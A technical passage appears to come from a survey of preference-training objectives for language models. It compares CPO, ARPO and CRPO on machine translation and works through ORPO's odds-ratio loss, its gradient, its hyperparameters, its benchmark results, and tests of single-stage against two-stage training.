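Xu and colleagues compared ARPO with other objectives on the group of languages they considered hardest: Chinese, Estonian, Finnish, Georgian, Japanese and Korean. All the runs in the table started from the same SFT model.

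| | BLEU, from English | COMET-22, from English | XCOMET-XL, from English | BLEU, into English | XCOMET-XL, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 | 32.1 | 77.4 |
| + DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 7.1 | 64.6 |
| + DPO with an SFT term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| + SimPO | 0.0 | 16.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| + SimPO with an SFT term | 23.3 | 89.7 | 78.7 | 26.6 | 76.5 |
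| + ORPO | 23.0 | 85.8 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| + CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 | 26.5 | 77.0 |
| + ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 | 32.2 | 78.4 |

In X-ALMA, CPO lowered BLEU by 4.3 points when translating from English and 5.6 points when translating into English, while the neural scores hardly changed. ARPO used the same pairs and didn't lower BLEU, so CPO's loss of word overlap came from its objective and not from the data alone. This loss is consistent with the collapse that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues saw when the human translation was always the preferred one, though it was much milder in X-ALMA.

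The model trained with DPO lost nearly all ability to translate from English, and the reference model did not prevent this. Adding an SFT term did, at least in this setting, and it also prevented SimPO's failure. That failure may be weaker evidence against the method, because Xu and colleagues give a β of 0.1 for all their preference training. SimPO multiplies β by an average log-probability instead of a total, so it needs a much larger β to produce a margin of the same size.

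ARPO scored higher than the SFT model on COMET-22 in all 98 translation directions and on XCOMET-XL in 95 of them. The gains were small. On the 2023 WMT test set, the average COMET-22 score rose from 85.7 to 86.1 for translation out of English and from 83.4 to 84.1 for translation into English.

### Choosing pairs from the model's own translations

Developers can also improve the preference pairs without changing the CPO loss. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each sentence from ALMA. For each pair, they chose a preferred translation that XCOMET scored above the model's default translation and a rejected one that it scored below. Translations from the same model tend to be worded in similar ways, so training on these pairs is less likely to teach the model to imitate or avoid a particular system's style.

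They built nine such datasets of varying quality. CPO worked best when the preferred translations scored about 5% above the default and the dispreferred ones about 10% below it. Very low-quality dispreferred translations hurt performance, much as artificially damaged ones had in the original CPO experiments. With the best dataset, KIWI-XXL for translation from English reached 83.47, almost the same as with the standard candidates, while chrF fell by only 0.38 points instead of 1.80. So most of the gain in neural scores doesn't require moving far from human wording.

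Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, also used a model's own translations but chose among them by how much the model had to learn. They sampled 64 candidates per sentence from the 7-billion-parameter ALMA and scored them with smaller versions of the two metrics behind ALMA-R. The highest-scoring candidate became the preferred response. For the dispreferred one, they took the candidate with the highest value of

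K [R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)] + [log π_ref(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)],

where R is the average metric score on a scale from 0 to 1, π_ref is the model before preference training and K is 50. The first part favours a clear difference in quality. The second favours pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

Suppose a preferred translation has a score of 0.95 and a log-probability of −24. CRPO rates each rival by adding 50 times the score gap to the rival's log-probability minus that of the preferred translation. A rival with a score of 0.85 and a log-probability of −20 gets 5 + 4 = 9. A much worse rival, with a score of 0.60 and a log-probability of −60, gets 17.5 − 36 = −18.5, and CRPO discards it because the model is already unlikely to produce it. CPO's gradient gives such easy pairs little weight, so CRPO in effect applies the same principle before training starts.

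The researchers compared these pairs with the original CPO triplets, the pairs built from the three standard candidates. They trained on both with DPO plus an SFT term, so the experiment tests the choice of pairs and not the CPO loss. On a 100-point scale, averaged over ten directions, the results were:

| | KIWI-XL | XCOMET-XL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-7B | 73.06 | 92.03 | 85.59 |
| Original triplets | 73.71 | 92.74 | 85.81 |
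| Best and worst of ALMA's own translations | 73.87 | 92.51 | 85.94 |
| CRPO pairs | 74.62 | 93.11 | 86.18 |

Cui and colleagues attribute the triplets' weaker results to the difference between the model's own output and text from other sources. Their ablation suggests that this is only part of the reason. Training on ALMA's best and worst translations worked about as well as training on the triplets, and most of the improvement came from also considering the model's confidence. CRPO's pairs were chosen using the metrics in the first two columns, so those scores favour it. COMET-22 wasn't used to choose the pairs, and CRPO still scored higher on it, though by only 0.37 points. On NLLB, an older type of translation model, CRPO's lead on COMET-22 was only 0.04 points (84.69 against 84.65).

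### Preference training for translation in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on preference pairs for translation still cites CPO. *CLewR* (2026), which studies the order in which a model should see its preference data, cites CPO and X-ALMA. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) cites CPO alongside *M²PO* (2025), a method that draws several pairs from each source sentence. *StalePO* (2026), which cites CPO, ORPO and SimPO, proposes an anchored token-level loss and learns from old post-edits, which are machine translations that someone has corrected. A post-edit usually shares most of its words with the original machine translation, so over-rejection would matter most in this kind of data.

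Developers can also train translation systems with reinforcement learning. *M²PO* cites RIVAL, a 2025 method that does this, and Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) cites both DPO and a reinforcement learning algorithm called group sequence policy optimization. These citations are weak evidence of how developers train the systems that people use.

### Independent metrics and human judgement

CPO's gains carry over to some metrics that weren't used to choose the pairs. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues graded their models with MetricX, a neural metric from outside the COMET family that estimates errors, so lower scores are better. With the standard candidates, CPO lowered the score from 1.83 to 1.64 for translation from English, compared with 1.77 for SFT. For translation into English, CPO lowered it from 2.42 to 2.27.

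But MetricX scores can fail to reflect serious damage, or at least differ sharply from other metrics. On the 2023 test set, when the CPO model trained to prefer every human version translated from English, its BLEU score fell from 29.43 to 15.54 and its XCOMET score from 86.19 to 81.01, while its MetricX score improved from 2.42 to 2.33. The model trained on ALMA's own translations provides stronger evidence for CPO. On the 2022 set, it improved on all three neural metrics in both directions, and its BLEU score from English fell by only 0.71 points.

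CPO produced less favourable results in X-ALMA, whose developers chose the preference pairs without using any metric. It raised COMET-22 by 0.1 points for translation from English, and lowered XCOMET-XL for translation both from and into English. The large gains reported for ALMA-R may therefore depend on using neural metrics to choose the pairs. Those metrics may identify better training examples, or the model may learn to score well on them and on related metrics.

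Human raters could distinguish between those explanations, but X-ALMA's evaluation is entirely automatic, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. The raters who preferred ALMA-R to its predecessor saw only translations from Chinese into English. A more informative test would have raters compare translations from English by two of the CPO models above, one trained with human translations among the candidates and one without. The first scores 1.63 points higher than the second on KIWI-XXL but 2.98 points lower on chrF.

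## ORPO: a preference penalty added to supervised fine-tuning

CPO, like DPO, normally starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. *ORPO*, a March 2024 paper by Jiwoo Hong, Noah Lee and James Thorne of KAIST in South Korea, proposed combining SFT and preference training. The method keeps the ordinary SFT loss and adds a penalty that grows as the dispreferred response becomes more probable relative to the preferred one. A developer can apply it directly to a pretrained model, using one set of preference pairs and one training run.

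### How training on good answers affects bad ones

To motivate the method, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues with a preferred and a dispreferred reply. They also tracked the log-probability of the dispreferred replies. The log-probabilities of both kinds of reply rose together, and the dispreferred replies sometimes became more probable than the preferred ones.

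The ORPO paper attributes the rise in the probability of dispreferred replies during SFT to the loss, which includes the probability of the correct token at each position but has no term for the other tokens. This is only part of the explanation, because the probabilities at each position add up to 1, so raising the correct token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others there. But a dispreferred reply soon departs from the preferred one, and its later words then follow text that the model didn't see in training. Mostly general features carry over to those words, such as the style of a conversation, which good and bad replies share. Some rise in the probability of bad replies is therefore a normal side effect of learning to hold a dialogue. The problem is that SFT does little to separate good replies from bad ones.

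Earlier researchers reduced repetition in generated text by penalizing the probability of recently used tokens. That approach requires a list of unwanted tokens at each step. ORPO uses the dispreferred response instead, so the preference data determine what to discourage.

### The ORPO loss

ORPO starts from a response's average log-probability per token:

log P_θ(y|x) = (1/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

P is therefore a kind of average token probability (the geometric mean). The odds of a response are

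odds_θ(y|x) = P_θ(y|x) / (1 − P_θ(y|x)).

Odds of 1 correspond to P = 0.5, and odds of 4 to P = 0.8. The odds ratio divides the odds of the preferred response by those of the dispreferred one, and the loss for one pair is

L_ORPO = −log P_θ(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log [odds_θ(y_w|x) / odds_θ(y_l|x)] )

The first term is the SFT term, averaged over tokens. The rest is the odds-ratio penalty, with λ setting its weight. For the example pair used throughout, the values are:

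| | Average log-probability | P | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −1.2 | 0.301 | 0.431 |
| Dispreferred response | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.582 |

The odds ratio is 0.741, and its logarithm is −0.300, which is negative because the policy gives the rejected response higher odds than the chosen one. The penalty before weighting is −log σ(−0.300) = 0.854. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 1.2 + 0.085, or about 1.285, so nearly all of it comes from the SFT term.

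Because ORPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, its odds describe a typical token rather than the whole response. In the example, the preferred response has odds of 0.431, but its total log-probability is −24, so the model would write it about 4 times in 100 billion attempts. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to generate it, which would be true if P were the probability of the whole response. But without the averaging, 1 − P would be almost exactly 1, and the odds ratio would be practically the same as the ratio of the two probabilities.

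When both total log-probabilities fall by 10, as in the previous sections, DPO's loss doesn't change. In ORPO, the preferred response's average log-probability falls from −1.2 to −1.7, while that of the shorter, rejected response falls from −1.0 to −2.0. The preferred response now has the higher average, so the penalty falls from 0.854 to 0.531. But the SFT term rises by 0.5, and the total loss rises to about 1.753. As in CPO, the SFT term discourages a general fall in probability that the preference term alone would allow or even reward.

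*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this role to that of the KL penalty in other methods, arguing that the SFT loss already keeps the model close to reasonable text. But, as with CPO, the loss keeps the model close to the preferred data, not to the starting model, so the comparison holds only for text that resembles the preferred responses. The guide's sample code for the TRL library passes λ as "beta", which is easy to confuse with the β in DPO and CPO. That β scales the difference between rewards inside the sigmoid, while λ multiplies the whole penalty.

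### The gradient and its two factors

The gradient of the penalty shows how strongly ORPO pushes each response. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). Here z is the log odds ratio, and σ(−z) simplifies to

δ = 1 / (1 + odds_θ(y_w|x) / odds_θ(y_l|x)).

The log odds of a response equal log P − log(1 − P). The gradient of log(1 − P) is −[P/(1 − P)] ∇log P, so the gradient of the log odds is

[1 + P/(1 − P)] ∇log P = ∇log P / (1 − P).

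Subtracting the two responses' gradients gives

h = ∇log P_θ(y_w|x) / (1 − P_θ(y_w|x)) − ∇log P_θ(y_l|x) / (1 − P_θ(y_l|x)),

and the gradient of the penalty, before multiplication by λ, is −δ · h.

Like the weight in DPO's gradient, the factor δ is larger for pairs the model ranks wrongly. In the example, δ is 0.575. The factors 1/(1 − P) are 1.43 for the preferred response and 1.58 for the dispreferred one, so the penalty pushes the preferred response's average log-probability up with a strength of 0.82 and the dispreferred one's down with a strength of 0.91. Multiplying by λ = 0.1 reduces these strengths to 0.08 and 0.09. The SFT term also pushes the preferred response's average log-probability up, with a strength of 1, about twelve times the penalty's contribution.

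The loss in *ORPO* is correct, but the paper's derivation of the gradient omits a minus sign, giving δ · h instead of −δ · h. A training step moves the weights against the gradient, so using the published formula would make the dispreferred response more likely. The mistake probably didn't affect the experiments, because training software normally computes gradients from the loss itself. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) gives the correct sign, but *DEGR* (2026), which adapts ORPO to re-ranking, repeats the error.

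Hong and colleagues also make an error in explaining the factor 1/(1 − P), which they say amplifies the gradient when P is low. The factor grows as P rises, from about 1.1 at P = 0.1 to 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9. Their next sentence, which describes faster adaptation to the preferred responses as their likelihood increases, fits the formula better.

However, δ shrinks as the preferred response becomes more probable, so the product of the two factors on the preferred side always lies between 1 and the odds of the dispreferred response. The dispreferred side has no such limit. If P is 0.3 for the preferred response and 0.9 for the other, the penalty pushes the first up with a strength of 1.4 and the second down with a strength of 9.5. The strongest correction therefore falls on dispreferred responses to which the model already assigns high probability.

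### Why use odds instead of probabilities?

A simpler penalty could use the log probability ratio, log P_θ(y_w|x) − log P_θ(y_l|x), but Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress dispreferred responses too much. To compare it with the log odds ratio, they drew 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1, treated each pair as the probabilities of two responses, and plotted both ratios. The log odds ratio covered a wider range. For numbers drawn this way, its standard deviation is 2.6, compared with 1.4 for the log probability ratio.

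The sigmoid loss becomes small only once its input is well above zero. A log odds ratio can reach a given value with a smaller gap between the two responses, so training can stop widening the gap sooner. A probability ratio needs a larger gap, so the dispreferred response has to become less likely. In a model that is still learning the basics of a task, this could also suppress words it needs for good answers, and Hong and colleagues warn that this may cause degeneration.

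How much this matters depends on the size of P. The table shows how low the dispreferred response's P must fall for each log ratio to reach 2, where the penalty is 0.127.

| P of preferred response | Required P with probability ratio | Required P with odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.30 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 0.60 | 0.081 | 0.169 |
| 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.549 |

At P = 0.90, the odds ratio is much more lenient than the probability ratio. The difference is modest at 0.30 and almost disappears at 0.03, because 1 − P is close to 1 for both responses. The random numbers in the demonstration are above 0.5 half the time, which makes the difference look larger than it would be for a model with low token probabilities. Low probabilities are most likely early in training on unfamiliar material, which is when the argument is supposed to apply.

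The demonstration also includes a probability ratio multiplied by β = 0.2, a kind of scaling that DPO and similar methods use. Multiplying by β makes the distribution much narrower. To reach a scaled value of 2, the unscaled log ratio must be 10, compared with 2 when β = 1. A test of odds against probabilities should use the same scale for both or tune it separately for each.

Hong and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with each ratio, using the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of dispreferred responses quickly fell below −4 (P below 0.02). With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The experiment supports the claim that the odds ratio suppresses dispreferred responses less, at least with those settings. It didn't compare the quality of the answers, so it can't show that the stronger suppression did harm.

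### A link to length-normalized preference losses

A theorem from Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, makes the similarity between the two ratios more precise. Write Δ for the preferred response's average log-probability minus the dispreferred one's. If Δ is at least zero, then

−log σ( log [odds_θ(y_w|x) / odds_θ(y_l|x)] ) ≤ −log σ( Δ / (1 − P_θ(y_l|x)) ).

The right-hand side is a preference loss without a reference model, based on the difference in average log-probability. It resembles SimPO's loss without the target margin, but it multiplies Δ by 1/(1 − P_θ(y_l|x)) instead of a constant β. This factor varies between pairs and is always at least 1.

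The proof reduces to an inequality between two numbers. Let a be P for the preferred response and b be P for the other. Because −log σ decreases as its input grows, it is enough to show that

log [a/(1 − a)] − log [b/(1 − b)] ≥ [1/(1 − b)] log(a/b).

The two sides are equal when a = b. As a increases, the left side grows at a rate of 1/[a(1 − a)] and the right side at a rate of 1/[a(1 − b)]. The first rate is larger when a is above b, so the left side stays larger. Zhao and colleagues state the result only for pairs the model ranks correctly, but it also holds for a below b, because the left side decreases more slowly than the right as a falls. In the example, where Δ is −0.2, the penalty is 0.854 and the bound is 0.864.

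The two losses are almost equal when Δ is near zero, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that one can understand ORPO as DPO with length normalization, no reference model and a different β for each pair. The approximation can be poor for pairs that are further apart: with P at 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.154 and the bound is 0.310. The equivalence is most useful for pairs that the model barely distinguishes, or when both responses have low token probabilities. It also applies only to the penalty, which is the smaller part of ORPO's loss at λ = 0.1.

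### The weight of the penalty

Hong and colleagues describe ORPO as needing no special hyperparameters besides the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data), but they set λ to 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.1 for Mistral. An ablation shows that the choice matters. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ and tracked the log-probabilities of both responses:

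| λ | Preferred responses | Dispreferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rise | Stay close to the preferred ones and don't fall |
| 0.5 | Rise | Fall |
| 1.0 | Fall | Fall further |

At the lowest setting, the model behaved much like one trained with SFT alone, and preferred and dispreferred responses had similar likelihoods. At the highest, even the preferred responses became less likely, despite the SFT term. By contrast, when Hong and colleagues retrained the earlier OPT-350M model using ORPO with λ = 1, its preferred responses were about as likely as under SFT, while the dispreferred ones became less likely.

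The example pair suggests how a preferred response can lose probability. With λ = 1, ORPO pushes the preferred response's average log-probability up with a total strength of 1.82 and the rejected response's down with a total strength of 0.91. The preferred response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 10, so both pushes come to 0.091 per token. Where the responses share words or phrasing, the two pushes roughly cancel, and small differences between contexts can make the net push downward. With λ = 0.1, the upward push per token is about six times as strong as the downward one.

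The value of λ also affected which tasks the Mistral model did well. MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations in eight categories, and GPT-4 grades the answers. The model trained with λ = 1 scored lower than the one trained with λ = 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but higher on science and technology, the humanities and roleplay. Hong and colleagues suggest that a larger margin adapts the model too closely to the preferred responses in the training set, which helps with open-ended writing but hurts on questions with a definite answer.

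*ORPO-Distill* (2025) trains a small student model on correct and incorrect lines of reasoning, and sets λ to 1 on the grounds that strong adaptation needs a large value. This is surprising because reasoning was weaker at that value in the ablation. But the settings differ, since a wrong line of reasoning gives the model a clearer target to avoid than an answer that a judge merely liked less.

Changing λ also differs from adding a β inside the sigmoid, a variant that *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* analyses. A larger λ strengthens the push on every pair by the same factor. β also determines how soon the push fades once the model ranks a pair correctly. At a log odds ratio of 2, the factor that replaces δ is 0.12 with β = 1, as in the original ORPO, and 0.45 with β = 0.1. With a very small β, training therefore keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already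 separates well.

### Win rates on small models

The most controlled experiments in *ORPO* used OPT models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, trained on either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. The SFT baseline was trained for one epoch on the preferred responses. The DPO and PPO baselines started from that SFT model, which ORPO did not need.

To compare the methods, Hong and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset and counted how often it scored ORPO's response above a rival's. The percentages are averages over three rounds of sampled responses:

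| Dataset and model | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF, 350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF, 1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback, 350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO beat SFT in every case, so the penalty helped beyond imitation of the preferred responses. It lost clearly to DPO on the smallest model with HH-RLHF, nearly tied with it in three cases and beat it with both 1.3-billion-parameter models. Hong and colleagues see a trend in favour of ORPO as models grow, but three sizes, all small by 2024 standards, are weak evidence of how it would perform on much larger models.

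The training settings could also explain part of ORPO's advantage. DPO ran for three epochs with β fixed at 0.1, while ORPO ran for ten. For both methods, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. For DPO this was usually the first or second, so more epochs would probably not have helped at that β, but a different β might have. The PPO baseline was trained with a reward model of 350 million parameters, while the larger one scored the results. Hong and colleagues cite this mismatch as a possible cause of PPO's low scores.

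The reward model's judgements are also limited because it was trained on the same preference dataset as the policies. A high win rate shows that a policy fits those preferences as the reward model represents them, but the experiment did not test whether people would prefer the responses.

### Results with Phi-2, Llama 2 and Mistral

For larger models, Hong and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback and evaluated on AlpacaEval 1 and AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 1 compares a model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, while AlpacaEval 2 compares them with GPT-4's. The reported win rates are not length-controlled.

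| Model | Size | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 + SFT | 2.7B | 48.37% | 0.11% |
| Phi-2 + SFT + DPO | 2.7B | 50.63% | 0.78% |
| Phi-2 + ORPO | 2.7B | 71.80% | 6.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B | 71.34% | 4.96% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 13B | 81.09% | 7.70% |
| Llama 2 + ORPO | 7B | 81.26% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr α | 7B | 85.76% | 8.35% |
| Zephyr β | 7B | 90.60% | 10.99% |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | 7B | 87.92% | 11.33% |
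| Mistral-ORPO-β | 7B | 91.41% | 12.20% |

Other developers had trained the Zephyr models from Mistral 7B, using SFT on dialogues from the UltraChat dataset and then DPO on UltraFeedback. After a single epoch of ORPO, Mistral-ORPO-β scored 1.21 points higher than Zephyr β on AlpacaEval 2, but each score has a standard error of almost 1 point, so the two models may be equally good.

Mistral-ORPO-β also had better data, a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-α used the original version and led Zephyr β by only 0.34 points on AlpacaEval 2, while trailing it by 2.68 on AlpacaEval 1. These results support the more limited claim that one run on about 61,000 examples produced a model roughly as good as Zephyr β, which was trained in two stages. ORPO also needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO's preference stage. Later researchers have compared one-stage and two-stage training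 under more equal conditions.

The Llama 2 results are harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues also trained Llama 2 with one epoch of SFT, and with SFT followed by three epochs of DPO, but both models produced output that "could not be evaluated". They take this as evidence that ORPO learns a new domain faster from limited data. A fault in the baselines' training is at least as likely, since SFT on Llama 2 usually produces a usable model, as it did for the translation system ALMA. Without working baselines, they can only compare ORPO with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF on different data, so ORPO's higher score is weak evidence about which objective is better.

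That leaves Phi-2 as the only model above 1.3 billion parameters with reported AlpacaEval scores for all three methods on the same preference data. ORPO's lead is large, but the baselines look weak. DPO raised the AlpacaEval 1 score by only 2.26 points over SFT, with a standard error of 1.77 for each score, and the SFT and DPO models almost never beat GPT-4. Better-tuned baselines might have narrowed the gap.

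On MT-Bench, the two Mistral models scored 7.23 and 7.32 out of 10, although they were trained only on single-turn conversations. They did better than the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat models in most categories but were weak at coding and mathematics. Hong and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of these tasks. In later comparisons, ORPO retained arithmetic ability relatively well.

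ORPO did much worse when Zhao and colleagues applied it to a model that was already instruction-tuned. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, used a reward model to select the best and worst, and trained on these pairs for one epoch. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.92% before training and 22.91% after ORPO. CPO reached 31.89%, DPO 37.95% and SimPO 47.96%.

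The weight of ORPO's SFT term may be responsible. Here, the preferred responses were the model's own, so imitating them could teach it relatively little. In a related test, Zhao and colleagues added an SFT term with a weight of 0.1 to length-normalized DPO, and the win rate fell from 44.27% to 39.90%. CPO also has an SFT term and still improved, so the balance between the SFT and preference terms probably matters more than whether an SFT term is present. ORPO also loses its main advantage in this setting, because the model no longer needs the SFT stage that ORPO was designed to combine with preference training.

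### Diversity of responses

Hong and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers vary. They sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts, converted each answer into a vector with Google's Gemini-Pro model, and computed the average cosine similarity between vectors, which is higher when the answers vary less.

| Similarity between answers | ORPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, same prompt | 0.891 | 0.801 |
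| Phi-2, different prompts | 0.517 | 0.602 |
| Llama 2, same prompt | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Llama 2, different prompts | 0.509 | 0.566 |

The ORPO models gave more similar answers to the same prompt and more distinct answers to different prompts. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and makes responses more specific to the instruction. One might also expect less variety for a single prompt because ORPO has no KL penalty, which helps to preserve variety.

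The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the ORPO and DPO models differ in their training stages and losses as well as in the use of a reference model. Poor output can also look diverse, because a model that often misses the point of a question tends to give answers that vary more between attempts. This could affect the Phi-2 comparison, where the DPO model was barely better than its SFT baseline. The Llama 2 comparison is weaker still, because the researchers could not evaluate the output of its DPO recipe on AlpacaEval.

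## Is one training stage as good as two?

ORPO's main appeal is that it doesn't need a separate SFT stage before preference training. Hong and colleagues supported this by showing that Mistral-ORPO-β nearly tied with Zephyr β, but those models were trained on different data. Alexey Gorbatovski and colleagues at T-Tech ran a better-controlled test in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained the same base model on the same preference dataset in either one stage or two. ORPO scored much higher with two stages, provided that the second stage left out the SFT term.

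### ASFT, a close relative of ORPO

The test also covered aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed in *ASFT* six months after ORPO appeared. ASFT also adds a penalty to the SFT loss and uses no reference model, but it scores the two responses separately instead of comparing them. With P and odds defined as for ORPO, the loss is

L_ASFT = −log P_θ(y_w|x) − λ [ log σ(log odds_θ(y_w|x)) + log σ(−log odds_θ(y_l|x)) ]

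The sigmoid of a log odds is just P, so this simplifies to

L_ASFT = −(1 + λ) log P_θ(y_w|x) − λ log(1 − P_θ(y_l|x)).

ASFT's penalty is therefore a second copy of the SFT term plus a term that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response. For the example pair, it comes to 1.2 + 0.459 = 1.659, compared with 0.854 for ORPO's penalty. Gorbatovski and colleagues show how the two are related. Writing P_w and P_l for the two responses' values of P,

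ORPO penalty = ASFT penalty + log[ P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w) ].

The added logarithm is never positive, so ORPO's penalty never exceeds ASFT's.

They infer that both penalties already contain the SFT loss, which could make the separate SFT term redundant. This holds fully for ASFT, whose penalty pushes up the preferred response's average log-probability with a strength of 1, however well the model ranks the pair. In ORPO, the added logarithm cancels most of that push once the preferred response is much more likely than the rejected one. Without the separate SFT term, ORPO only compares the two responses, while ASFT still trains the model to imitate the preferred one.

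Wang and colleagues argue from ASFT's gradient that the method isn't sensitive to the model it starts from. They tested ASFT on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. ASFT won 32.5% of comparisons, DPO 31.8% and ORPO 28.4%. But every run started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't test whether a developer can skip SFT.

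### The same data in one stage and in two

Gorbatovski and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and used only UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs. Their two-stage runs began with one epoch of SFT on the preferred responses, followed by one epoch on the pairs. The single-stage runs trained on the pairs for one or two epochs. For these, the researchers tried three learning rates and four values of λ, and for the second stage of the other runs they tried three lower learning rates. The best results were:

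| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| ORPO, single stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| ASFT, single stage | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ASFT with its SFT term | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then ASFT without its SFT term | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

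Moving the SFT term into its own stage raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.3 points, to about DPO's level. The standard deviations of these scores are below 1 point, so evaluation noise can't explain the gain. ASFT improved by only 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, which could be noise, and by 3.1 on Arena-Hard.

An earlier SFT stage did not improve ORPO as long as the second stage kept the SFT term. This suggests that the original loss works less well because it keeps training the model to imitate the preferred responses when the model should be learning to tell good responses from better ones. It would also explain ASFT's small gain, since deleting ASFT's SFT term leaves the second copy inside the penalty.

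A wider hyperparameter search might narrow the gap, although 9 points is a lot to recover. Single-stage ORPO did best at the highest learning rate and the highest λ tried, so higher values might have improved it. The best λ was 1, ten times the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral. ORPO with its SFT term in the second stage also did best at the highest learning rate tried.

### What a β adds

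Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested both penalties with a β inside the sigmoid, where β = 1 gives the original losses. To tune β, they first trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues, then applied each preference loss to UltraFeedback. The best β raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT compared with β = 1. On a Reddit summarization task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate rose by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

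The example pair suggests why ASFT benefits so much. At β = 1, its penalty pushes the preferred response's average log-probability up with a strength of 1 and the dispreferred one's down with a strength of 0.58. At β = 0.1, the strengths are 0.075 and 0.077. A small β therefore makes the loss mostly contrast the two responses rather than imitate the preferred one, which ORPO's penalty does even without a small β.

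With β tuned for every method, the best AlpacaEval 2 scores were 28.25% for ORPO, 27.65% for SimPO, 26.82% for DPO and 20.82% for ASFT. ORPO's lead depended on finding the right settings. When the scores of each method's three best configurations were averaged, ORPO's 25.67% fell behind SimPO's 26.99% and DPO's 26.16%. ORPO can evidently match DPO, but only in a form that gives up its distinguishing feature, single-stage training.

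Gorbatovski and colleagues found that on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all four losses that compare the two responses (DPO, SimPO, ORPO and IPO, a DPO variant with a squared loss) beat all four that score each response separately. Differences were small on the 3-billion-parameter model. They attribute the advantage to the fact that a comparison is unaffected by any change that raises or lowers both scores for a prompt equally, while separate scoring uses some of the model's capacity on such changes. In a toy experiment with tiny neural networks, the accuracy gap appeared only when the data contained a bias of this kind and the network was of intermediate size.

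Using a reference model in the loss made no consistent difference to the best score. On mathematics problems with Qwen 2.5 14B, for instance, ORPO and DPO both averaged 32.8%. The reference model did make quality fall less often when the learning rate was high relative to β.

### Why merging the stages could hurt

One likely cause is the learning rate. In the two-stage ORPO run, the rate was 6 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the preference stage, twelve times lower. Meng and colleagues used an even wider gap, with 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for SimPO. A single-stage run has to use one learning-rate schedule for both SFT and preference training. Adjusting λ doesn't solve this, because it changes the balance between the two loss terms and not the size of the training steps.

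The order of learning may matter too. A base model hasn't yet learned the form of a chat reply, and the dispreferred response is usually a decent example of it. The penalty lowers the probability of this response from the first step, which works against part of what the SFT term is teaching. A small λ limits this effect but barely separates the two responses, and a large one slows the learning of what they share. With two stages, the model learns the form before any penalty applies.

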